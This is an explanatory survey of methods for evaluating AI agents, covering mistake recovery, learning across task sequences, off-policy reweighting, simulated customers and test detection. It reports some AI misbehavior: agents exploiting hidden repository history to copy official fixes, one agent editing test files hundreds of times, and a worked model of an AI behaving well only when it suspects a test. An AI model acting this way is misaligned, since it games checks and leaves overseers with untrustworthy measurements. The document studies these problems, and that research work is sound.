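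Retrying helps a model less when its failed attempts stay in the context. On one problem set, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 52% of the time, but only 18% of the time after seeing a wrong draft. For a model with those success rates on a single problem, a second try would raise the chance of success to 77% if it started afresh, but only to about 60% if it could still see the failed attempt.

Agents have much more trouble recovering from a mistake when they get no sign that they made one. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line and getting a message that the change had succeeded. They restored the situation just after each mistake and let 12 models continue from it, so every model faced the same problem even though the test was live. For a full recovery, a model had to fix the mistake,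 damage nothing else, finish the task and, if there was a simulated user, tell them about the mistake.

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Across all models, the figures were 2% and 5%. Telling most models that they had made a mistake, or even where, made little difference. The environment's code ruled out a fix for 15 of the 129 mistakes. Even for mistakes that Dokme and colleagues had already fixed themselves, GPT-6.1-sol with a plan fully recovered only 54% of the time.

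These rates are far below those of Duan and colleagues, but the two studies counted different mistakes. Dokme and colleagues selected mistakes that had already changed records or settings, and the models usually had to continue from another model's work. Duan and colleagues also counted slips such as typing in the wrong box, which are often visible on the next screen. An agent's r therefore depends on whether its mistakes are visible in its surroundings, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

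A live test can miss these mistakes too if it grades only the finished task. In the part of the study that used everyday apps, models completed the task in 84 runs but left the original mistake uncorrected in 40 of them. In some cases, that mistake was a duplicate payment.

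## What should be measured when an agent learns from one task to the next?

Benchmarks usually clear an agent's memory before every task, so it can't carry mistakes or useful discoveries from one task to the next. In April 2025 the AI researcher Shunyu Yao objected to this practice in an essay, *The Second Half*, arguing that people do real work in sequence. A Google engineer gets better at fixing issues in the company's code as she gets to know it, while a coding agent under test fixes many issues in the same repository without becoming familiar with it. Yao thought researchers lacked both the benchmarks to show that long-term memory was needed and the courage to question the i.i.d. assumption.

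Many benchmarks now test whether an agent learns from one task to the next. An early one, *EvaLearn* (2025), has 182 sequences of seven related problems, which a model solves in order. Benchmark designers have to decide what to report, because the accuracy of an agent with memory can change as it completes more tasks.

### Five invoices

Suppose an assistant enters invoices for a firm. Some suppliers write dates with the day first and others with the month first, and nothing on the invoice shows which. After each invoice an accountant checks the date. The assistant notes which format was right and uses it for the next invoice. Without a note, it assumes the day comes first.

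Five invoices arrive, three with the day first (D) and two with the month first (M). If the firm erases the note each time, the assistant gets three right in any order. If the firm keeps the note, the assistant gets four right in the order DDDMM, missing only the first M, but just one right in the order DMDMD. The average over all ten possible orders is 2.2. So keeping the note helps when invoices with the same date format arrive together and hurts when the formats alternate.

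The score also depends on how similar the tasks are. If all five invoices have the month first, the assistant gets four right with its note and none without it. The score depends on when the firm measures it, too. Suppose the firm tests the assistant on ten other invoices, six with the day first, and doesn't let it change its note during the test. The assistant would get six right if tested after the third invoice of DDDMM, but only four if tested after the fifth.

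### Yardsticks that need no fixed distribution

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecaster only by the forecasts it actually made, one after another, and by what then happened. He called this approach prequential, short for "predictive sequential". Applied to a learning agent, it uses each case first as a test and then as a lesson:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(f_{t-1}(x_t),\,y_t\big)$$

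Here f_{t−1} is the agent after t−1 tasks. It answers case t before learning from it, so the tester doesn't need to hold out any cases. For DDDMM the result is one mistake in five.

This average has a clear meaning even if the agent and the tasks both keep changing. Given everything that happened before task t, the agent has some chance of failing that task. Hoeffding's margin applies to the difference between the observed failure rate and the average of these chances. The margin is the same as for a fixed model on independent cases, because the proof's limit on each factor holds whatever came earlier. But the average describes only the stream that occurred. The 80% on DDDMM can't be used to predict the result on DMDMD or to measure how much the assistant gained by learning.

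Regret compares the agent with simpler alternatives. It is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)-\min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a)$$

For the first five invoices, the best fixed choice is to assume that the day always comes first, which results in two mistakes. The assistant makes one mistake on DDDMM, for a regret of −1, and four on DMDMD, for a regret of 2. Some learning methods guarantee low regret on any sequence of tasks. One picks at random among N fixed choices, favoring those that have done well so far. With suitable settings and losses between 0 and 1, its expected regret over T tasks is at most √(T ln N / 2), or about 19 mistakes for 1,000 invoices and two formats.

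An agent can have low regret and still perform badly, because the best fixed choice may itself be poor. For example, an assistant that reads every supplier's dates in the same format can misread some of them, while one that looked up where each supplier was based might get every date right. Regret is also calculated as if the tasks would have been the same whatever the agent had done. If a coding agent's bad edit causes the next bug report, the log doesn't show which tasks a different agent would have faced.

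*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a third measure called gain, which is a system's score with its memory minus the same system's score without it. The task's difficulty for that system affects both scores, so the difference isolates what memory contributed. The table applies these measures to the invoices. The last column shows how many of the ten other invoices the assistant would get right with its final note.

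| Invoices | Right with resets | Right with memory | Gain | Regret | Right on ten others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDDMM | 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 | 4 |
| MMDDD | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| DMDMD | 3 | 1 | −2 | +2 | 6 |
| MMMMM | 0 | 4 | +4 | +1 | 4 |

DDDMM gives the best score of the three mixed orders but leaves the assistant with the less useful note. MMMMM gives the largest gain, mostly because the assistant does so badly without memory.

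### The same tasks with and without resets

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested Yao's objection on ordinary benchmark tasks. The researchers had agents work through up to 20 errands on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 issues from one code repository, in a single session, and compared the results with separate runs of the same tasks. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 1.7 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively, of their scores in the separate runs, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. All three had fixed between 50% and 54% of the coding issues in the separate runs, so those scores did not predict the difference.

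The agents did become familiar with the code. They opened 24% to 32% fewer files per issue and began editing sooner. But unlike Yao's engineer, they didn't fix noticeably more issues, so familiarity mainly saved them work. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its effort the most, and it edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 when it started afresh.

Averages also hid a loss of consistency. GPT-5.4's average on the coding issues fell by 0.2 points, but the share it fixed in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. One possible reason is that agents reuse their own shortcuts. On the smartphone, one agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts and kept using it in later tasks. Runs using scripts with this kind of limit succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 87% for runs using scripts that checked whether they had fetched every record, though the tasks in the two groups may also have differed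 in other ways.

Froger and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on sequences of smartphone tasks. Its score on the coding issues rose from 25.6% to 42.0% without resets but only from 45.8% to 48.0% with them, so testing only with resets would have missed most of the improvement.

### How much order matters

Froger and colleagues kept each sequence in one order, so they couldn't measure the effect of order. Lin, Liu and colleagues measured it in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), using agents that trade in a simulated market and write down what they learn. They ran the agents through the same five learning episodes in three orders, then froze the notes and tested the agents on new episodes. A method called SkillOpt beat an agent without notes by 5.6 points in the original order but trailed it by 3.9 in the reverse order. Another, SkillBoost, trailed the agent without notes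 by 0.2 in the original order and beat it by 5.9 in reverse. In the third order, the best method was a simpler one that trusted a rule only after several episodes had confirmed it.

This test was small, with ten opportunities to update the notes in each order, but chance probably can't explain all of the result. When Lin and colleagues ran one set of SkillBoost notes 50 times on a familiar kind of episode, nine in ten results were between −1.2 and +1.6.

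Mixing different kinds of task can help one memory method and hurt another. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The model averaged 45.8% without memory. With ACE, which adds lessons to the agent's instructions, it averaged 47.1% when each benchmark had its own memory, but 42.4% when all the tasks were mixed in one stream with a shared memory. With A-Mem, which retrieves relevant notes for each task, the same change raised the average from 47.7% to 50.4%. When the customer-service tasks had their own memory, A-Mem averaged 50%, plus or minus 36 points, across three shuffled orders of the same tasks.

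### Repairing old failures and solving new tasks

A company may care less about an agent's score during a stream of tasks than about whether the agent has learned anything it can use elsewhere. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, measured both. For each model, they assembled a stream of tasks it had failed in all three attempts. The agent learned only from its failures and never saw the official verdicts. After each update to its notes, it retried once the tasks that update was based on. At intervals, the researchers froze the notes and tested the agent on a fixed set of tasks outside the stream.

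On copies of four websites, agents solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the tasks they retried, but most finished at or below their starting score on the held-out tasks. On a discussion forum, for example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 11.1% of the tasks it retried, but its held-out score fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. Extending the stream to 800 household tasks in a text-based simulator didn't produce lasting gains either. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which uses streams of interdependent tasks, also finds that recovering through retries differs from learning across tasks.

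The evidence for repair is weaker than it looks because an agent may succeed by luck after repeated failures. An agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail it four times in a row about 66% of the time. Changes on held-out tasks can also be small. The forum had 27 held-out tasks, so that model's decline amounts to two tasks. But the lack of transfer recurred across models, methods and environments. Even when annotators removed every incorrect note, four of five agents did no better on held-out tasks than with no notes.

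Agents that learned from successes improved more on held-out tasks, but they had a different stream of tasks, which the model could already solve reliably. The results show that solving a failed task on a second try is poor evidence of having learned a general lesson, but they don't show that agents can't learn from experience in general.

### When the rules change during the test

Notes can also go out of date. In one *Continual Learning Bench* task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the tester renames tables and reformats columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The tester schedules this change, so it happens whatever the agent does, unlike changes caused by deploying a model.

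Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback. To combine results from six domains, they divided each system's gain by the largest possible improvement over its score without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the best result of any system, 25.4% of the possible improvement, when it kept its full history, and 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead.

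*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice an unannounced change. The agent chooses among four actions, and a hidden rule determines which is best. It can try out cases of its own before each batch of test cases. At some point, one factor in the rule is replaced by another, and the effect of a second factor is reversed. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67. Removing the change raised the average by 6.2 points. Keeping the change but letting the models see earlier test cases raised it by 9.4, so gathering evidence was at least as much of an obstacle as the change.

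Protecting old skills can prevent an agent from adapting. In one of Lin and colleagues' market tests, a proposed set of notes raised the score on the first task after a rule change by 12.1 points but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. SkillBoost rejects updates that make too many earlier tasks worse, so it discarded the notes. None of the tested methods adapted reliably to changed rules.

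Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use a set of software tools, then renamed or redefined some of them before testing it. One tool that had multiplied numbers by 0.5 in training multiplied them by 0.1 in the test, with its description updated to match. Performance fell to varying degrees, whether the model had learned from examples or by reinforcement. This kind of test can reveal a habit left over from training, but not how quickly an agent recovers when a tool changes partway through a task.

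### What resetting is good for

A test with resets matches the working conditions of some products, such as a support chatbot that begins every conversation without memory. Resetting also lets models be compared under the same conditions. Without it, two models soon have different notes and files, so the thirtieth task is no longer the same for both.

Resetting the agent between tasks also makes tests easier to repeat. A tester can run 40 separate tasks at once, but must run a sequence of 40 one at a time and start over to try another order. For this reason, *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) uses a single order per dataset for most of its main experiments. Forty tasks have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, so a tester can only sample them. Each sequence also counts as one independent result, because earlier tasks can affect later ones. Froger and colleagues' 420 coding issues form 11 sequences,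 so they provide only 11 independent results.

The cause of a failure is easier to identify after a reset. An agent that fails its thirtieth task in a session may have damaged a file, relied on an outdated note, lost information when it summarized its history, or stopped checking its work. Froger and colleagues didn't separate these causes. Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of the notes by repeating each test with the notes switched off, but this doesn't show which note caused the problem.

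However, resetting can hide behavior that matters in use. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, Froger and colleagues' agents discovered that they could look up the official fixes in the repository's hidden history, and by the third task they were solving everything. This never happened with resets, because each one erased the discovery. That kept the flaw from inflating the scores, but it also hid how agents would exploit the flaw if they had time to find it.

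Researchers also disagree about which tasks to put in a sequence. Asawa and colleagues reject chains of ordinary benchmark tasks, because a strong model can solve those without learning anything along the way. Froger and colleagues reply that tasks designed to reward memory can't show whether keeping a session open helps or hurts with ordinary work. Each is right about a different claim, and the same applies to the choice of scoring method:

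| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reset before every task | How well the agent does from a fresh start | What it does with accumulated notes and files |
| One stream, scored as it goes | How well the agent did on those tasks in that order | Other orders, and how much learning helped |
| Same stream with and without memory | Whether memory helped on that stream | Whether the lessons apply elsewhere |
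| Regret | Whether a fixed choice would have done better | Whether any of the choices was good |
| Retry after learning | Whether the agent can now solve a task it failed, if plain retries serve as a control | Whether it can solve new tasks |
| Frozen notes on held-out tasks | How useful the notes are for new tasks at that point | Later learning or forgetting |
| Scheduled change of rules | How well the agent adapts to that change | Other changes, including those the agent causes |

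## Can old records or simulated users replace a live trial?

A company that already runs an agent has records of what the agent did and how customers responded. Before letting a new agent deal with customers, the company can reweight those records to estimate how the new agent would have done, or have it talk to simulated customers.

### Weighting one case

Suppose a tester draws cases from a distribution p_test, while the cases in use follow p_use. Multiplying and dividing by p_test gives:

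$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\ell(x)]=\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[w(x)\,\ell(x)]\qquad\text{with}\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

Statisticians call w the importance weight. The spam filter, for example, has a risk of 3% where half the mail is spam and 4.2% at an office where four-fifths of the mail is spam. A tester who has only the half-spam mail can give each spam email a weight of 1.6 and each legitimate one a weight of 0.4, which yields a weighted loss of 4.2%.

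This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case that occurs in use has some chance of appearing in the test. If the office gets Portuguese email but the test contains none, there are no Portuguese examples to give more weight to.

### Weighting a whole run

For an agent, each case is a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory τ depends on the policy π and on how the environment responds:

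$$P_\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

When the tester divides the new agent's probability by the old agent's, the environment's factors cancel:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

So the tester needs to know only how likely each agent was to take each recorded action, not how customers or websites respond. Multiplying each run's result by its weight and averaging gives an estimate that is right on average. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The cancellation works only if the environment responds to a given action as it did when the records were made, so the method can't account for people adapting to the new agent after its release.

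The estimate can be extremely imprecise. Suppose the old agent chose between two actions at random, and the new one picks the first 90% of the time. The weight for one step is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the old agent picked the first action and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 otherwise. These weights average 1, but their squares average (3.24 + 0.04)/2 = 1.64. Over 20 steps the mean squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000.

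Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use the standard measure of what this costs, the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

By this measure, 20,000 logged runs contain about as much information as one. The new agent would pick the first action at least 18 times out of 20 in about two-thirds of its runs. The old agent did that about once in 5,000 runs, so the log contains about four such runs. A typical logged run, with ten of each action, gets a weight of 0.00004.

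How much information reweighting loses depends on how much the agents differ. If the new agent picks the first action 55% of the time, the mean squared weight is only 1.22 after 20 steps, and the same log provides about as much information as 16,400 runs. Reweighting can therefore evaluate a slight revision of an agent much better than a redesign.

Several refinements help. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes one for runs that produce a result at every step. Later actions can't affect an earlier result, so the tester weights each result only by the ratios up to that point. In the example, this reduces the mean squared weight for the fifth result from 20,000 to 12. It doesn't help if the only result comes at the end, such as whether an agent completed a booking. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) proposes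 shrinking the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but no longer right on average.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes weights that avoid the long product by comparing how often the two agents take a given action in a given situation. If all 20 steps in the example presented the same situation, the mean squared weight would stay at 1.64. But a language agent's situation usually includes everything in its context, so each history counts as a separate situation and the new ratio equals the old product. More records also don't help if the old agent never took the action.

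### Adding a model of the results

Testers can also train a value model, which predicts the result of taking a given action in a given situation. They then average its predictions over the actions the new agent would take. This avoids large weights, but wrong predictions bias the estimate. Jiang and Li note that testers generally can't tell from the data how large the bias is.

A doubly robust estimate uses the records to correct the model's predictions. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) introduced it for one-step decisions of this kind. With r as the recorded result and r̂ as the prediction:

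$$\hat V=\sum_a\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\,\hat r(s,a)+w\,\big[r-\hat r(s,a_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Suppose the first action succeeds 80% of the time and the second 50%. The new agent takes the first action 90% of the time, so its true success rate is 77%. A model that predicts 70% for the first action and 50% for the second would estimate the agent's success rate at 68%. In the records, the first action's success rate is ten points higher than the model predicts. That action makes up half the records and has a weight of 1.8, so the correction adds 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 = 9 points and raises the estimate to 77%.

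The estimate is right on average if either the action probabilities or the predictions are right. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero, whatever the weights. If the probabilities are right, the correction cancels the model's mistakes on average. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong on average. The records also have to be independent of the new agent and the value model, much as a held-out test set has to be independent of the model it tests.

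In this example, the variance per record falls from 0.71 with weighting alone to 0.27, so the tester needs about 60% fewer records for the same precision. A live trial would have a variance of 0.18. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) tested the method on benchmark data and two large real-world problems, and concluded that it almost always improves on weighting alone.

Jiang and Li extended the method to whole runs by applying the correction at every step. A good value model removes much of the variance that comes from the old agent's random choices, but not the variance that comes from the environment. Suppose the model is perfect, but each 20-step run ends in success or failure with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 in a live trial, but reweighting the old records multiplies that variance by 20,000, to about 5,000. Jiang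 and Li prove that in some settings no unbiased estimate can have lower variance than theirs.

### Choosing news stories

Old records work well for one-step choices, especially if the old system chose at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested this on Yahoo's front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. For ten days, the site showed some visitors a randomly chosen lead story from a pool of about 20, which produced about 40 million records.

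To evaluate a new way of choosing stories, the researchers went through the site's records of visits one by one and kept only those where the new method would have picked the story the visitor actually saw. Because the site had chosen stories at random, these records were a fair sample of all visits. The click rates calculated from them closely matched those of a live system over the same ten days, both for individual stories and for each day overall.

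With 20 stories, this method discards 95% of the records, but Yahoo had so many that the rest were enough. When a run consists of 20 choices between two actions, only about one in a million randomly logged runs would match a given sequence.

Even Yahoo's visits weren't entirely independent. A live system often showed the same winning story to a returning visitor, who might be less likely to click on it again. Li, Chu and colleagues had to count consecutive views of a story by one person as a single visit. The live systems also followed business rules missing from the records, such as showing a particular story at a set time. These rules changed the click rates of different systems by similar proportions, so the replay was more reliable for comparing systems than for predicting how many clicks each would get.

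### Replaying a language agent's records

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested what happens when people replay longer runs this way without weights. Some companies use a router, software that chooses which of several models handles each step. Developers often test routers on recorded runs, assuming that a model taking over partway through would have done as well as it did in its own recorded run.

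Gonuguntla took coding runs by a small and a somewhat larger model, restored the files and conversation at a chosen point, and let the other model continue. In control runs, the same model continued. After an early switch from the smaller model to the larger, only 3% of the remaining recorded steps matched what the larger model did. After an early switch the other way, 8% matched. In the controls, 27% and 74% matched, so some of the mismatch came from random variation in the models' outputs.

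In at least 97% of cases, the replay correctly predicted whether the switched run would solve the task, but only because nearly every run failed. It missed all three successes and predicted two that did not happen. This was a small pilot with models that solved at most 3% of the tasks by themselves, so these five errors are weak evidence of how often replay would mislead in practice.

Weighting the old agent's records properly would be difficult. Gonuguntla points out that a language agent can write almost any text as its next action, so the old agent would have been very unlikely to produce most of what the new one writes.

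Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem with single replies, since each reply is a long series of word choices. They compared five versions of an assistant on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 in place of expensive human grading. When they reweighted logged replies, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of versions correctly, about the same as guessing.

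A high effective sample size does not show that a log covers the actions a new agent would take. If an old agent takes the first of two actions once in a million times, a log of 1,000 choices will almost certainly contain only the second. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, but the log contains no information about the first action. In Landesberg and Narayan's data, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were of a kind that a substantially different version typically wrote, compared with 90% of that version's own replies.

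The researchers got better results by letting each version write new replies and having a cheap AI judge grade them. They adjusted the judge's scores to match a small sample of GPT-5's grades, and this method ranked 94% of pairs correctly. The same adjustment worked for three of the other versions, but the adjusted scores were much too high for one that the researchers had made deliberately unhelpful. They therefore recommend collecting a small sample of expensive grades for each new version.

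The old agent's probabilities are often unknown because the records come from a mixture of prompts, settings and versions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a model of the environment on the records and letting the new agent act inside it. This removes the need for weighting, but the simulation has to be accurate.

### Putting people in the simulated customer's place

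A simulation can produce responses to actions that no earlier agent took. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models trained to predict the next state of structured text environments do so correctly about 99% of the time. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error and errors were never corrected, only about 82% of 20-step simulations would stay correct throughout. Testers can often avoid this problem for databases and websites by running the real software on an isolated computer, but they can't run a copy of a customer.

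τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, combines working software with a simulated customer. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model receives instructions such as returning an air purifier, and plays the customer. The agent has to follow company policy and can look up and change orders in a database. It passes if the database ends up exactly as expected and its messages contain the required information.

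For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer on all 165 tasks. They also ran the tasks with 31 simulators in place of the people, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The table compares people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
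| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the person gave a name and postcode without writing a full sentence, and sent eight messages before the agent resolved the request. GPT-4o, simulating the user, gave complete information in polite sentences and needed three messages.

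Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 to summarize the differences between simulated and real users. It averages four measures of behavior, one of how often the agent succeeds, and one of how the customer rates the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people, compared with one another in the same way, scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and GPT-5 scored 72.4.

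The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable of the 31 simulators, but the usual overestimate was smaller. It did worse than with people when paired with four models trained to imitate users or humanlike behavior. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the task instructions.

Prompting a simulator to act more like a person didn't easily fix this. When GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its messages became less polite, as intended. But it also expressed too much uncertainty, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks tested.

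The people in this study were paid to play a role, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently again. Replacing the simulator with people also didn't settle what counts as success. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, because τ-bench may reject a good alternative solution, and a customer who can't see the database may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order.

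### Errors that an average hides

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that the errors depend on the task and on who the customer is. With GPT-4o as the agent, changing the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised success on the shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then sorted tasks into six levels by how many of five simulated runs the agent had passed, picked three tasks from each level, and had people in four countries play the customer.

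With customers in the United States, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated rate by 15 points on average across the six levels. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had failed every simulated run, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had passed three of the five. Its overall success rate of 45.2% was close to the simulated average of 50%, but that average is 50% by design, so the similarity doesn't show that the simulation was accurate.

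Chance probably explains part of the first gap, since an agent that passes a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Chance doesn't readily explain the second gap, because a pass rate of 60% is close to the average.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, though the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. Among younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

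Simulated customers also gave a misleading picture of why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on how accurately the agent carries out requests and miss how it handles customers who misunderstand the task or leave something out.

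A simulator trained on real conversations has the same problem as old records, because the old agent influenced how the users behaved. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) examines simulators trained on conversations that someone labeled afterwards. A customer labeled "frustrated" may have become frustrated because the old agent made mistakes. A simulator trained on such labels can produce a frustrated customer even when the new agent makes no mistakes. The paper recommends using descriptions that were already true before the conversation began, or updating the descriptions at each step.

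Cooperative simulated customers also rarely do the unusual things that expose an agent's weaknesses. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save conversations partway through and continue them with a different customer reply. On the airline tasks, six full conversations per task revealed at least one failure on 40 of the 50 tasks. Two full conversations and four such continuations per task revealed failures on 43, with slightly less computation. But their method picks the replies that differ most from the originals, so it helps find failures but doesn't estimate how often they would happen. To forecast that, a tester would have to weight each reply by how often real customers give it.

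### Planting faults in a simulator

A simulator can be wrong in many ways, so a high similarity score may be weak evidence that it is accurate. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested such scores by deliberately breaking a simulator in ten ways, such as making it approve broken work, pursue a different goal, give up too early or favor one agent. They then checked which existing evaluation methods gave the broken simulator a lower score.

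Three earlier sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults. The behavioral part of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index detected none. It compares overall patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a simulated customer who sends a realistic mix of short and polite messages but asks for the wrong thing. None of the four methods detected the favoritism, although it changed how the agents ranked.

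The November study proposes testing simulators at three levels: whether they rank agents correctly, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each simulated user keeps to the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. The tests caught all ten faults the researchers designed, but the same researchers designed the tests, which may do less well on faults they didn't think of. One group-level measure improved when the researchers ended conversations too early, because the intact simulator talked more than real users do and the shorter conversations looked more realistic.

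They then compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions, and none was best at all three levels. The reference ranking of nine agents came from real users' reactions. The simulator that behaved most like real users as a group, which was based on Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with this ranking on about 26 of the 36 pairs of agents. An older design called SimulatorArena agreed on about 30, though it was less realistic at both other levels. The same AI model classified the real and simulated reactions, so any bias it has could inflate the agreement.

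### Checks against live data

Reweighting old records fails when the new agent takes actions that the old agent did not. A tester can often detect this without a live trial by giving the new agent the recorded situations and checking whether it picks actions that the old agent also took. Simulation fails when simulated users respond differently from real customers, and a tester cannot detect this from the simulation alone.

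| Substitute | What it relies on | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of one-step choices | Random choices in the records, and visits that don't affect one another | Compare predicted and live results for at least one system over the same period |
| Reweighted runs | Known action probabilities, and an old agent that sometimes did what the new one does | A small live trial of the new agent, to compare its actions and results with the records |
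| Value model | Accurate predictions for the new agent's actions | Live results for those actions, especially ones that are rare in the records |
| Simulated users | Replies and judgments like those of the real users | People doing a sample of the same tasks with each agent, with results split by difficulty and user group |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend checking results from simulated users by having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones, then seeing whether the agents rank in the same order as they did with the simulated users. Agreement between several simulators can't replace this check, because they may all be too cooperative.

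The tester can also use the people's results to correct the simulated score, much as a doubly robust estimate corrects a value model. Suppose an agent passes 75% of 1,000 tasks with simulated customers. The tester then runs it on another 100 tasks, once with a simulated customer and once with a person. If it passes 16 of these only with the simulated customer and 4 only with the person, the simulated pass rate is 12 points too high, and the corrected score is 63%.

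The margin of error is then about 8.9 points. Testing with the 100 people alone would have given about 9.5, so the 1,000 simulated conversations add almost no precision. If the results had differed on only 4 tasks, and the agent had passed all 4 with the simulated customer but failed them with the person, the margin would be 4.7 points, as good as a live trial with about 360 people. The simulator reduces the live testing needed only if its results match those from people on nearly every task. The tester also has to repeat the comparison for each agent, because a simulator may make the tasks easier for one agent than for another, and an agent may behave differently if it recognizes that the customer is artificial.

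## What happens when a model can tell a test from real use?

Recognizing a simulated customer is one case of a wider problem. Test cases can look the same as real ones to the tester but contain a difference the model detects, such as a company that doesn't exist. If the model acts on that difference, its score measures only how it behaves in tests. The test distribution is then wrong in one respect, because signs of a test are common in it but rare in real use.

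Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases but never when it detects a test, and it detects 90% of tests. In the other 10% it behaves as it does in real use, so the measured rate is 0.1 × 2%, or 0.2%. Testing a million cases would narrow the margin of error to under 0.01 percentage points, but the estimate would still be a tenth of the real rate. A company relying on it would expect 2,000 incidents in a million real conversations and get about 20,000.

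Let q be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehavior when it does, and b its rate when it doesn't. If a and b are the same in the test as in use, the test's error is:

$$r_{\text{test}}-r_{\text{use}}=(q_{\text{test}}-q_{\text{use}})(a-b)$$

In the example, the error is 0.9 × (0 − 2%), or −1.8 percentage points. It disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't affect its behavior. If the model is more reckless when it thinks nothing real is at stake, a is higher than b, the error is positive, and the model looks worse in tests than it is in use. So a high rate of suspicion isn't enough to determine whether a score is wrong, or in which direction.

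### Three ways to measure suspicion

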